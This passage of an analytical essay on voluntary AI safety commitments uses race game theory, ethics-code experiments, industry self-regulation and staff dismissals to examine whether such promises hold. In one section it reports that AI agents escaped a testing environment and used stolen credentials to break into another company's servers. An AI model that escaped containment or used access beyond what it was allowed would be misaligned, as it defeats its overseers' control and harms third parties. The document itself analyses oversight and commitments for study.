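The "then" half of these commitments can also fail. Anthropic described its nearer safety levels in detail but left the later ones largely undefined because it did not yet know what they would need. Some of the protection it had in mind may be more than any single company can provide. The research organisation RAND has said that stopping the most capable state hackers from stealing a model is "currently not possible". If-then commitments therefore work best for the next step or two. For more distant models, where the stakes may be higher, developers again face the lack of knowledge that Collingridge described.

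That makes quick revision attractive. Collingridge thought prediction was hopeless, so he advised people to prefer decisions whose mistakes they could discover quickly and correct easily. Anthropic published three versions of its framework in about two and a half years and calls it "a living document".

Croy objects that this flexibility costs money, and that nobody can tell how much to spend on it without some idea of how serious the mistakes will be. Croy argues that most technologies lie between complete ignorance and knowledge that comes too late. This seems true of AI. Developers can't say exactly what a model will do in two years, but they know enough about fraud, hacking and disease to prepare for some kinds of harm.

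A more serious problem with quick revision is that a company can use it to weaken a promise as easily as to improve one. Anthropic's 2026 version, for example, added safety goals that it describes as public targets and not "hard commitments". Outsiders may be unable to tell an honest correction from a retreat under pressure, especially if the company explains both by saying that circumstances have changed. The ACM's slow procedure at least gave members several chances to object. A company could keep some of the speed and some of the chance to object by tightening its rules immediately but loosening them only after public notice and a delay, provided it could not drop the notice and delay requirement itself.

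### Duties that do not depend on the model

Rapid progress most weakens rules that depend on a fixed description of the technology. Test scores can pass a threshold before anyone has agreed what the threshold means, and a year-long study may describe a model that few people still use. Speed affects other duties less. A developer can report a serious accident within a set time however new the model is, and some laws now set such deadlines. A company can also let inspectors in without anyone having to predict what they will find. Inspectors need regular training and access to current models to keep their knowledge up to date, but legislators do not have to rewrite the right of entry for each release.

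A duty to stop on evidence of danger can also outlast any particular model. Its effect depends more on who has to produce the evidence. If a company must stop only when somebody shows that its model is dangerous, it can carry on while studies are slow and ambiguous. It could not do so under a stricter rule that let it continue only while it could show that the model was acceptably safe. The stricter rule will sometimes delay a harmless product. That delay is reasonable where the possible harm is a pandemic, but it would be hard to justify for a program that sometimes gives bad restaurant recommendations.

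## When a voluntary commitment holds under competition

A promise to stop if there is evidence of danger is hardest to keep when a rival hasn't made the same promise. Philosophers who write about self-binding usually start with Ulysses, who wanted to hear the Sirens although their song lured sailors to their deaths. He had his crew tie him to the mast and told them to ignore him if he begged for release. The philosopher Jon Elster used the story as a model of self-binding in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979).

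Bruno Verbeek explains that Elster thought Ulysses needed more than a firm resolution. In Elster's account, people prefer whatever they choose when they are free to choose. Once Ulysses hears the Sirens' song, he prefers to steer towards it, and he will if he can. He therefore has to act earlier to limit his later options. The rope does this only because other people hold it, since Ulysses would soon have undone a knot he could reach.

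In *Ulysses Unbound*, Pelc (2026) asks how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust. In the story, Ulysses had warned them, and wax in their ears kept them from hearing him. A company's staff have a harder job, because the managers who published a safety promise may later explain, sincerely, why it no longer makes sense. Many of the staff may also own shares that would gain value if the company releases the model.

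Elster later had doubts about applying the story to politics. Many writers had described constitutions as devices by which a people protects itself against its own unwise decisions. The historian Jens Arup Seip objected that in politics people only ever try to bind others. In *Ulysses Unbound*, Elster (2000) called this too stark, but closer to the truth than the idea that constitution-making is essentially self-binding. He pointed out that Ulysses constrained his rowers too, by putting wax in their ears.

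This correction applies to AI companies too. Under competition, a developer may be able to limit itself only if its competitors have to accept the same limits. Critics may still reasonably be suspicious when it asks for an industry-wide rule, because it is trying to bind its competitors.

### What makes a promise credible

Rivals and governments will rely on a promise only if they expect the company to keep it. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, studied how people create that expectation. He noted that textbooks count the right to be sued among a corporation's legal privileges. It is a privilege because without it a company would struggle to borrow money or sign a contract, since nobody would have a remedy if it broke its word.

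A company can stake its reputation instead, but this works only if outsiders know what it promised and can see what it then did. A penalty can also be weak if the party who would collect it can be paid to cancel it. Schelling imagined a house buyer who bets a third party $5,000 that he will not pay more than $16,000. The seller then has to accept $16,000 or lose the sale, unless the seller finds the third party and offers a modest sum to cancel the bet.

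For a safety promise, these points suggest four conditions:

- The trigger is clear enough for the company and its critics to agree on whether the promise applies. Schelling observed that visible loopholes weaken a threat, and they presumably weaken a promise too.
- Outsiders can observe a breach. This may mean writing the promise in terms of something visible that nobody cares about for its own sake, as an employer pays a salesman for sales because effort is hard to measure. The amount of computing power that goes into a model is easier to check than whether its developers took adequate care.
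- A breach costs the company more than it gains.
- The company cannot revise the promise by itself when keeping it becomes expensive. The chapter on constitutions in Elster's *Ulysses Unbound* quotes Spinoza on the kings of Persia, whose subjects worshipped them as gods but who could not repeal an established law.

A safety framework that a company's own board can amend fails the last condition, even if it meets the others. Elster's opening chapter, *Ulysses Revisited*, lists some milder devices that would help, such as making an option more expensive or delaying access to it.

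### A game with two companies

A simple game shows how much a company must stand to lose from breaking a commitment for the commitment to hold. Suppose two companies are developing competing models, and each can either hold back for more safety testing or rush. The numbers below are made up and represent what each outcome is worth to each company.

| | B holds back | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
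| A rushes | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 3 by holding back and 4 by rushing. If B rushes, A gets 1 by holding back and 2 by rushing. Rushing is better for A either way, and likewise for B. So both rush and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both held back. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, the standard example of a collective action problem, in which each party gains by defecting but all would be better off if none did.

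*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) gives a reason to expect payoffs roughly like these in AI. A lab that speeds up keeps the whole benefit of arriving earlier, including better odds of leading the market, but bears only part of the extra risk of catastrophe, because a catastrophe would ruin its rivals too.

Now suppose A makes a promise it cannot break, and B promises nothing. B still does better by rushing, so A gets 1, the worst result in the table. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) states that no unilateral commitment leads to mutual cooperation in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Anthropic has similarly argued that competition is a reason not to pause alone.

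Restraint by one company can still do the public some good. In Gan's illustrative scenario, three labs race from AI that automates coding to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. They take 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. A common rule stretches this to 69 months and cuts the risk to 6 percent. If one lab alone adopts the slower pace, its rivals cut the share of computing power they put into research from 50 to 35 percent, and the risk falls to 57 percent. The public gets about a quarter of the protection that the common rule would provide, and the restrained lab gives up most of its chance of leading. Gan took the 75 percent as an assumption from a forecasting group's scenario, so the comparison is more informative than the risk figures. Rivals' responses also depend on the size of the prize, and under some assumptions a little restraint by one lab makes the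 others speed up.

A penalty on both companies changes the game. Rushing gains a company exactly 1 whatever its rival does (4 instead of 3, or 2 instead of 1). If a company that rushes expects to lose more than 1, holding back becomes the better choice in every case. The expected loss is the penalty multiplied by the chance of having to pay it, so the rule is:

penalty > gain from rushing ÷ chance of detection

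With a 25 percent chance of detection, the penalty must exceed 4. If rushing were worth an extra $1 billion, the fine would have to exceed $4 billion, or $10 billion if the chance of detection were 10 percent. Whether a legal fine is large enough therefore depends on how likely a violation is to be detected. Larger fines can make up for poor inspection only to a point, because a company cannot pay more than it has. The penalty must also apply to both companies. If it applies only to A for breaking its own promise, A holds back, B rushes, and A's payoff is again 1.

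### When the companies meet again

Companies release one model after another, so if one company rushes a release, its rival may respond in later ones. Suppose the two companies play the game repeatedly, and each holds back until the other rushes, then rushes in every later round. A company that cheats gains 1 in the current round (4 instead of 3) and loses 1 in every later round (2 instead of 3).

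Let *w* be the weight a company gives to the next round compared with the present one. A round two steps away has weight *w*², and so on. The later losses add up to *w* + *w*² + *w*³ + …, which equals *w*/(1 − *w*). This sum is at least 1 when *w* is at least 1/2, so holding back is stable without a regulator if both companies give the next round at least half the weight of the present one.

The weight *w* depends on both the company's patience and the chance that there will be another round. A company that thinks there is a 60 percent chance the race will be decided this round has a *w* of at most 0.4, so it rushes. If both companies know which round is the last, neither has a reason to hold back in it. The threat of retaliation then can't deter either company from rushing in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible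 AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) suggests in a note that very fast progress could make AI development more like a one-shot game, with less incentive to cooperate.

A large final prize can have a similar effect. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game that lasts at least five rounds and then has a 20 percent chance of ending after each one. An unsafe move takes a player 1.5 steps forward, while a safe move takes the player 1 step and costs 1. The chance of another round is 80 percent, well above one half, but the prize for each round is only 4, compared with 100 for the whole race. In the experiment, falling behind led to unsafe development.

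Permanent retaliation is also fragile, since a single misunderstanding would start a race that never ends. Askell and colleagues note that some forgiveness can prevent this.

Secrecy makes cooperation harder still. If A discovers B's cheating only after two rounds, B gains 1 in each round before the losses begin. The weight on the next round must then be at least 0.71 to deter B from cheating. With a delay of four rounds, it must be at least 0.84. This matters in AI because companies can use a model internally for months before outsiders see it.

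*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reaches similar conclusions with a more realistic model. Two companies choose at every moment how fast to advance, from 0 to a top speed of 1, while safety research advances at a fixed speed *g*. Whenever the leading company's capabilities are ahead of safety, a disaster may occur that permanently ends both companies' profits. A company's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate β.

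The result depends on how dangerous racing is, which Fudenberg and Koh summarise as a single effective rate of disaster. If the rate is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), the companies cannot sustain a safe pace. If it is above (1 − *g*)α, pacing is stable and constant racing is not. Between these limits, either pacing or constant racing can happen. In one example, the limits are 0.5 and 1 and the rate is 0.9. A leader that slows down against a rival that always races, and then has to resume racing, does about 1.5 percent worse than if it had raced all along. Both companies would do better by pacing together, but neither can bring that about simply by slowing down.

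Pacing is easier to sustain when companies are more patient and safety research is faster. A longer delay before rivals can see a company's progress makes pacing harder to sustain, at least at intermediate levels of risk. The model gives less reason to expect restraint when harms fall on other people, because its companies hold back only to protect their own profits.

### A race with a finish line

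In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled a one-time race to build the first true AI, which they assumed would be extremely powerful. Each of *n* teams has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its project then succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If another team succeeds, a loser gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams, so at *e* = 1 losing to a successful team is as bad as a disaster.

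Suppose no team knows its own capability or any other team's. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by µ. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* times *e*. But there is a one in *n* chance that the team would have won anyway, and in that case the cut raises the risk of disaster by the same amount. The gain and the loss balance when *s* = µ/(*en*), so the chance of disaster is 1 − µ/(*en*), or zero if µ is at least *en*.

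With µ set to 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Everybody knows every team's capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |

More teams and more enmity between them both raise the risk here. More surprisingly, the risk can also rise when teams know their relative positions, because a leader with a close rival cuts back on safety to stay ahead.

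This seems to contradict Fudenberg and Koh's finding that hidden progress makes restraint harder, but the two models differ. Armstrong's teams choose only once, so learning that a rival is close can tempt them to cut back on safety but can't help them punish anyone, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's companies can respond to what they learn. It may therefore be best for inspectors to reveal whether a company is keeping its safety promises without revealing how good its next model is, although the two will be hard to separate in practice.

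### From dilemma to coordination

Armstrong and colleagues leave out customers, courts and regulators. Askell and colleagues, who were at OpenAI when they wrote their paper, include them and reach a more hopeful conclusion. They ask why drug companies, which also profit from being early, do not race to the bottom on safety. They think the most plausible answer is that regulation, liability and market forces make drug companies bear more of the cost of safety failures.

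They identify five things that make cooperation more likely: more trust that others will cooperate, larger gains from cooperating together, smaller losses from cooperating alone, smaller gains from exploiting someone else's restraint, and larger losses if everyone defects. These factors depend on one another. In the two-company game, trust alone is not enough, because even if A is certain that B will hold back, A gets 4 by defecting and only 3 by holding back too.

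But suppose customers avoid products from companies that skimp on testing, so a company rushing alone gets only 2.5. Let *p* be A's estimate of the chance that B holds back. Holding back is worth 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*) to A, and rushing is worth 2.5*p* + 2(1 − *p*). Holding back is better when *p* is above two-thirds. If holding back alone were also worth 1.5 instead of 1, *p* would only need to be above one half.

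The game is now a Stag Hunt, named after two hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. It has two stable outcomes, one where both companies hold back and one where both rush. Neither company wants to exploit the other any more, so each mainly needs assurance that the other will do its part. That is an easier problem, and better communication can help solve it.

AI companies may not be playing this easier game. Customers can punish a rushed product only if they can tell that the company rushed it, and Askell and colleagues expect most customers to have little information about how safe an AI system is. They also acknowledge that, in practice, companies can cooperate to different degrees and may disagree about whether one of them has broken an agreement.

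### "I will if you will"

In the original game, where rushing alone is worth 4, A's best option is a conditional promise. If A can commit to holding back if B does and rushing if B rushes, and B has to move first, B gets 3 by holding back and 2 by rushing, so it holds back. A then gets 3 as well, compared with 2 if it makes no promise and 1 if it promises unconditionally to hold back. If B rushes anyway, A rushes too and gets 2, the same as with no promise.

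Schelling's analysis of a similar game shows how much this depends on enforcement. Once B has held back, A could still get a payoff of 4 by rushing, so B will hold back first only if A's promise is enforceable. If both move at the same time, both need enforceable promises.

A must also be able to see what B is doing. If B only pretends to hold back, it gets 4 when it fools A and 2 when it doesn't, so pretending is better for B if it has a more than even chance of fooling A. Whenever B fools A, A gets 1 instead of 2. If a B that intends to rush would fool A one time in four, the conditional promise is better for A than silence only if A thinks the chance that B will genuinely hold back is more than one in five.

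A unilateral promise can be enough in the Stag Hunt. Once A has bound itself to restraint, B gets 3 by joining in and only 2.5 by rushing. A conditional promise matters most when developers are strongly tempted to exploit a rival's restraint.

Two companies can both say "I will if you will" and then both rush without either breaking its word. To avoid this, each can make its promise depend on what the other has committed to, not just on what the other does. The formal version of this idea is program equilibrium, which *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) traces to a 2004 paper by Tennenholtz. Each player submits a computer program that can read the other's. If both submit a program that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself, they cooperate fully, even in a game played once. But a trivial difference in the code would prevent cooperation, and *Learning to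 Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* notes that revealing source code may be impractical.

Companies could get some of the same effect by signing a single agreement that comes into force only when every company it names has signed, provided that a third party can enforce it. If more than two companies are involved, they would have to decide how many signatures are enough. Requiring every frontier developer to sign would let any one of them block the agreement, but letting it come into force without one would leave that company free to rush while the rest hold back.

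Schelling recommended small steps for parties that do not yet trust each other. If two people each agree to give the Red Cross a million dollars on condition that the other does, each may be tempted to cheat once the other has paid. If they divide the money into many small payments, neither risks more than one payment at a time. AI companies could build trust similarly. For example, two companies could each delay a release by two weeks for outside testing, and agree to a longer delay only after the other has done the same. This would not reassure a company that believes two weeks could decide the race.

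## Whether codes change what individual developers do

Models of AI races treat each company as a single player, but in a real company, employees write the software and run the tests, and they sometimes refuse to. A code of conduct that changed what those employees do could make a company more careful even when its managers would rather rush. The evidence on this comes from a few experiments, many workplace surveys and some interviews, and hardly any of it concerns people who build frontier AI models.

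### An experiment with the ACM code

McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill ran the most direct test in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (2018). They gave 11 short ethical dilemmas to 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers in the United States. Each participant imagined being the new lead developer at a fictional company. About half read that the company's culture was based on the ACM code of ethics, and saw a brief version of the code with a link to the full text. The others read only that the culture was based on strong ethical standards.

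The researchers first tried interviewing people about ethical decisions in their own work, but found that interviewees might not remember any or might not want to discuss them face to face. They therefore took most of their dilemmas from 82 posts about ethics on a question-and-answer site for programmers. They borrowed others from a 1998 experiment by Cleek and Leonard, who had tested corporate codes on business students and found no significant effect. The ACM experiment repeated Cleek and Leonard's method with different people and a different code. Because people don't need a code to answer easy questions, the researchers favoured dilemmas that had divided a small trial group.

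One dilemma resembled a real dispute in which an engineer at the self-driving car company Waymo took the company's code home and soon left to work for Uber. In the experiment, the developer could download data to a personal hard drive and keep working at home, or stay longer at the office. Participants could also say they were unsure. Among the professionals, 84 percent chose to stay at the office, both in the group that had seen the ACM code (41 of 49) and in the group that had not (47 of 56).

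None of the 11 dilemmas produced a statistically significant difference for students or professionals. The researchers also tracked whether the students had opened the full code or spent at least thirty seconds on the background page. Excluding those who had done neither did not change the result.

Most people chose the cautious answer to the Waymo dilemma anyway, so the code could do little to help. It could have helped much more with a dilemma resembling the "Dieselgate" scandal, in which Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to pollute less whenever they detected an official inspection. The counts imply that 42 of the 105 professionals were willing to write software that evades a test, including 21 of the 49 who had seen the code and 21 of the 56 who had not.

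The headline of NC State's press release, *Code of Ethics Doesn't Influence Decisions of Software Developers*, claims more than these results support. By a rough calculation, an experiment of this size could reliably detect a shift of about 26 percentage points among professionals, or 33 among students, on a dilemma that split the control group evenly. It could easily miss a smaller shift. For the test-evading software, the results are compatible with the code reducing the share of professionals who would write it by 13 points, or increasing it by 24. McNamara and colleagues also tested each dilemma separately, so they could have missed a small improvement spread across all of them. A code that changed even five decisions in a hundred would be worth having, because showing it to people takes little effort.

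The study also compared the ACM code with a general statement about ethics, so its results do not cover companies that never mention ethics.

The experiment also measured only what participants said they would do. People probably flatter themselves, but both groups had the same reason to. A more serious problem is that the imaginary office had no deadline and no manager. A real deadline might make people forget the code, so the experiment may make codes look better than they are. But a developer in a real office can show the code to a manager, or might have discussed it with colleagues for years. Only 39 of the 105 professionals had known beforehand that the ACM had a code of ethics. The experiment is fairly good evidence that reading an unfamiliar code for a few minutes won't greatly change anyone's judgement, but it has little bearing on codes that carry penalties.

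Knowing about a real case may have made a difference. When the researchers asked afterwards whether the students had recognised any news stories, 19 mentioned the Volkswagen scandal. None of those 19 had agreed to write the test-evading software, compared with 12 of the other 44. Knowledge of the scandal was not randomly assigned, so the students who knew about it may have been more interested in ethics. Still, Mittelstadt thought medicine benefits from its long record of cases, and a case in which a company paid about $30 billion may be easier to remember than a principle about avoiding harm.

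Earlier experiments in other fields had given mixed results. McNamara and colleagues cite six studies that found fewer unethical decisions where there was a code and two that found no significant effect. They also cite research on computer abuse, such as writing viruses, which found that codes had little effect on information systems employees and that denial of responsibility had a larger effect.

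Nobody seems to have repeated the ACM experiment since 2018, or run a similar one on AI developers. Two recent studies cover related topics, but neither tests whether a code changes how people build software. *Who Speaks for Ethics?* (2025) surveys 217 software practitioners about their ethical concerns and what they think determines the priority ethics gets. *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (2026) examines how computer science students in Canada and the United States think about ethics when they search for jobs.

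Developers have started to hand some of their decisions to coding agents, which are AI systems that write and edit software with limited supervision. They guide these agents with configuration files, which contain instructions. *Ethics by Configuration* (Gao and Banyongrakkul, 2026) examined 40,079 such files from 8,893 projects on the code-sharing site GitHub and sorted a sample of their statements about ethics into 30 categories. These statements mainly concerned other developers and project maintainers, whereas published ethics frameworks aim to protect users and society. Researchers have not yet tested whether the agents follow these ethics instructions.

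An agent may also make a choice with ethical consequences without mentioning it. *(No) Separation of Concerns* (2026) lists as an open question whether developers notice fewer ethical issues when they work with agents. If they do, an ethics code for human developers will lose some of whatever effect it has, because developers can't apply it to decisions they don't notice.

### Moral reminders and cheating

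Companies often ask staff to reread a code every year and confirm they have done so. Part of the idea is that people behave better when they have just been thinking about right and wrong. Some of the best-known evidence for this came from *The Dishonesty of Honest People* (Mazar, Amir and Ariely, 2008).

In one experiment, 229 people received a sheet of number grids and were asked to find two numbers in each grid that added up to 10. Two participants, chosen at random, would receive $10 for every grid they reported solving. Before the task, some participants wrote down as many of the Ten Commandments as they could remember, while others listed ten books they had read in high school. After the task, half of the participants tore out the worksheet and reported their own score, so nobody could check it.

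Among participants who could cheat, those who had listed books claimed to have solved 4.22 grids on average, and those who had recalled the Commandments claimed 2.77. Participants who could not cheat solved about 3.1 grids whichever list they had written. The reminder therefore seemed to eliminate cheating. The difference of 1.45 grids was about half as large as the typical variation between individuals (Cohen's *d* = 0.48).

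In *Registered Replication Report on Mazar, Amir, and Ariely (2008)*, Verschuere, Meijer and colleagues (2018) repeated the experiment with 5,786 students in 25 laboratories, using a protocol that the original researchers had approved. Their main analysis covered 4,674 participants from 19 of the laboratories. People who recalled the Commandments claimed 0.11 more grids on average than those who listed books, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.09 fewer to 0.31 more. The effect size was −0.04, a tiny difference opposite to the predicted direction. Results varied between laboratories no more than would be expected by chance, and the reminder did not work noticeably better where participants were more religious.

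This is much stronger evidence than the null result for the ACM code, because the confidence interval excludes anything close to the original effect. But there may have been little cheating to prevent. Students who had listed books claimed only 0.15 more grids when they could cheat than when they could not, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The gap was larger when Verschuere and colleagues compared the claims with answers that experimenters had checked, although careless marking by honest students could also have caused it. The Commandments did not reduce that gap either.

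A company's code might work differently from the Ten Commandments because it can name the exact conduct it forbids and an employee may have signed it. Verschuere and colleagues suggested that future research test non-religious reminders, such as an honour pledge. Until someone shows that such reminders work, a company has little reason to believe that having staff click once a year to confirm they have read its code makes them more honest.

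### What surveys of workplaces found

An employee may work under a code for years, so surveys of workplaces could detect effects that a short experiment would miss. Individual surveys have produced conflicting results. Adams, Tashchian and Shore (2001) questioned 766 American workers and concluded that codes reduce violations. Farrell, Cobbin and Farrell (2002) questioned 545 employees and 25 managers at eight companies and concluded that codes don't reduce them.

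*Bad Apples, Bad Cases, and Bad Barrels* (Kish-Gephart, Harrison and Treviño, 2010), one of the best-known meta-analyses, combined the results of many studies from three decades of research on unethical choices at work. It found that merely having a code made no detectable difference, but that people made fewer unethical choices where employees said their organisation enforced its code.

An earlier meta-analysis, Schell-Busey's *The Deterrent Effects of Ethics Codes for Corporate Crime* (2009), was more favourable to codes. It found that they had a significant positive effect on ethical decisions and behaviour, as did enforcement and support from top management. The two analyses differ on whether having a code is enough, but both support enforcing one. Schell-Busey recommended that regulators and companies rely mostly on persuasion and use sanctions only where it fails.

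Surveys that ask employees whether their company has a code of ethics can reveal little about how the company behaves. Enron employees could have truthfully answered yes, but before the company collapsed, its directors waived provisions of the code so that the chief financial officer could benefit from transactions involving the company.

Even the finding about enforcement is mostly a correlation. Managers who take misconduct seriously probably enforce the code, but they probably also hire carefully and avoid setting impossible sales targets, and any of these might explain why employees behave honestly. Many surveys also ask the same person about the company's enforcement and about misconduct, and someone who likes the company may give a flattering answer to both. Misconduct could also lead to enforcement. A company that has just had a bribery scandal may write a strict code and punish several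 people, so a survey that year would find strict enforcement alongside a lot of misconduct, and enforcement would look ineffective or even harmful.

Researchers could separate these explanations by introducing enforcement at randomly chosen offices of a large company and comparing them with the rest. They would need to count breaches in a way that did not depend on enforcement, because an office that looks harder for misconduct will find more of it. AI companies could run such an experiment on minor rules, such as a requirement that teams document their tests, but it would hardly work for rules meant to prevent a catastrophe, because those might be broken only once in a decade.

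*The Effectiveness of Business Codes*, by Kaptein and Schwartz, attributes the conflicting results to inconsistent definitions, weak data and methods, and a lack of theory. For example, a one-page statement of values and a long manual on gifts and expenses can both count as a code. One researcher may call a code effective if employees know what it requires, while another may look for fewer violations. They can then reach opposite conclusions about whether codes work, even if they agree on the facts.

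*Toward Effective Codes* (Kaptein, 2011) examined whether a code's effect depends on its content, how often and how well the company communicates it, and whether senior and local managers build it into the organisation. Together with the existence of a code, these factors explained 32 percent of the unethical behaviour that employees had observed, whereas the existence of a code alone explained very little. Some codes were counterproductive, possibly because a code with high ideals makes staff cynical when they see their managers ignoring it.

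*Good apples in good barrels* reports that conscientious people are more responsive to code enforcement, though it warns that the evidence for enforcement rests on a limited number of studies. The finding is surprising if enforcement is mainly a threat to people who would otherwise misbehave. Perhaps enforcement also shows careful employees which of the company's many rules to take seriously. An AI company that has hired conscientious people might therefore gain more from enforcing its safety rules than its managers expect, and trusting its staff would be a poor reason not to enforce them.

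### Ethics staff inside technology companies

Surveys rarely show what happens when someone tries to apply a code to a product. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali and colleagues (2023) carried out 25 interviews with people whose job was to bring ethics into technology companies, and observed workshops and training programmes. The interviewees' coworkers mostly liked their aims, but putting those aims into practice was harder because the companies' stated policies had little connection with how teams worked.

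The ethics workers described obstacles that had little to do with anybody's moral views. Teams organised their work around product launches, so an ethical concern usually threatened a launch date as well. Companies rewarded what they could measure, and staff found ethics hard to measure. Frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships the ethics workers relied on. They had little formal power, so they had to use persuasion and diplomacy to change how their companies worked. Ali and colleagues concluded that individuals took on great personal risk when they raised problems, especially people from marginalised backgrounds.

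*Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024) reports more recent interviews, conducted between February and July 2023, with 26 AI ethics professionals at eight American technology companies. They too lacked authority over products, but they made more progress when they could present an ethical concern as preparation for regulation or as a matter of product quality. The quality argument works for a hiring tool that rejects good candidates, because the customer also wants the problem fixed, but not for a product that does exactly what the customer wants and harms somebody else.

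The same interviews show that contractors and volunteers did an important part of the work, alongside full-time staff. Neither group is well placed to hold up a launch, because a company can decline to renew a contractor without dismissing anyone, and a volunteer has another job to protect.

Interviews are better at explaining how an obstacle works than at showing how common it is. Frustrated people may be more willing to talk, and people who have left the field may be hard to find. Both studies also finished their interviews before Anthropic published its first safety framework later in 2023. Such a framework should help in principle, because an employee can cite a public promise by the company instead of arguing from general ethics. Whether it helps in practice depends on what happens to employees who cite it.

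### Three dismissals at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate. In October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, gives both sides' explanations.

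OpenAI said it had dismissed them for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation found that they had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The company did not say publicly what information was involved.

The researchers accused OpenAI of putting its corporate interests ahead of safety. Korbak said he was told he had been dismissed for how he communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the researchers said he had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. They urged OpenAI to keep its promise to allow outside safety monitors into the company, and warned that its statements about the dismissals had discouraged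 open disagreement.

Both accounts could be partly true. The researchers may have broken a rule about information while trying to do their jobs, and OpenAI may have applied that rule more strictly because of what they were saying. It would help to know whether OpenAI had also dismissed employees who shared similar material for commercial reasons, which would support its explanation, or had only warned them, which would support the researchers' explanation.

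The ACM code would not settle the dispute. Under the code, members should report signs of danger but also respect confidentiality. The exception is evidence that somebody has broken the law, the organisation's rules or the code itself, which members should disclose only to appropriate authorities. An employer and a worried employee are likely to disagree about whether METR counts as an appropriate authority, and for which documents.

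OpenAI has secrets it ought to keep. An employee who revealed how to steal a model, for example, could do great harm even with good intentions, so a company cannot let each person decide what to share. But OpenAI wrote the policy, investigated the breach and chose the penalty, and critics have no way to check whether it did so fairly. The dismissals may also affect OpenAI's remaining researchers. If they don't know exactly what the three did wrong, the safest course for their careers is to tell outside evaluators as little as possible.

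### When a code helps someone object

Some Volkswagen engineers complained to their managers about the emissions software, but according to McNamara and colleagues they did not go to the authorities. They already thought something was wrong, so a better statement of principles would probably have added little. A rule that specified where else to report the problem and protected them for doing so might have helped more.

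Suppose an engineer at an AI company thinks a model needs another week of testing, and the manager wants to release it on Friday. If the company's code says only that safety comes first, the manager can sincerely answer that the team has been careful. If the code prohibits releasing a model until a named test is complete, the manager must either wait or ask for an exception. The request leaves a record, and somebody has to sign it. The engineer also doesn't need to claim better judgement than the manager's, which is a great help to a junior employee.

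However, a specific rule is of little use if the only person who can receive the complaint is the one who wants the release. The engineer needs to be able to complain to someone with the authority to delay it, and preferably to someone outside the company as well. The code should specify which documents the outside person may see. Otherwise the engineer may have to choose between leaving out the evidence and breaking a confidentiality policy.

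Developers who refuse a request may also lose their salary, shares and perhaps a visa that depends on the job. Most cannot justify refusing, as a doctor can, by saying that they might lose their licence if they complied. Legal protection for whistleblowers can reduce the risk of objecting. A company's promise not to retaliate is less reassuring, because the company usually decides whether it has kept it.

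A code can also make engineers less isolated when they object. An engineer who refuses alone may lose the job while a colleague does the work anyway. If everyone on the team knows that the rule exists and expects the others to follow it, refusing becomes less risky for each of them. Companies face the same assurance problem in a Stag Hunt. A published rule is an easy way for colleagues to reach an understanding before any of them is under pressure.

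That advantage may shrink as coding agents improve. A manager who needed five engineers to build something questionable had to persuade all five, or at least keep them from talking to each other. If agents can do most of the work, the manager may need to persuade only one engineer, or none.

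## What voluntary codes achieved in other industries

The first AI safety framework dates from 2023, so nobody yet knows how a decade under one affects a company. Chemical and nuclear companies have had industry codes for about four decades. In the United States, some chemical companies joined their industry's code and others did not, but the law required both groups to report their toxic emissions. Researchers could therefore test whether members behaved better than similar nonmembers.

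### Responsible Care

In 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole chemical industry's reputation. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), cite polls in which favourable opinion of the American chemical industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. Apart from people who lived within a few miles of a plant, the public did not distinguish one company from another, so a careful company could do little to repair its own reputation while others remained careless.

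The Chemical Manufacturers Association, now the American Chemistry Council, responded in the late 1980s with a programme called Responsible Care. The association required all its members, about 180 companies that made most of the industry's output, to adopt it. The programme had ten principles and more than 100 management practices, but no targets for results. Its pollution code, for example, called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying how much, so a company could arguably comply with trivial cuts, such as using less office paper.

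Each company assessed its own progress every year, and no outsider had to check the assessment. When King and Lenox wrote, the association had never expelled a member for falling short. A board member described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust rules were part of the reason, because they limit the penalties that competitors may impose on each other.

Some economists expected such a programme to fail, since companies could use the label without doing the work. Other scholars thought that embarrassment in front of other chief executives, new norms and shared know-how might be enough for it to succeed. To find out, King and Lenox studied 3,606 chemical plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. In 1990, 130 of the companies were members of the programme.

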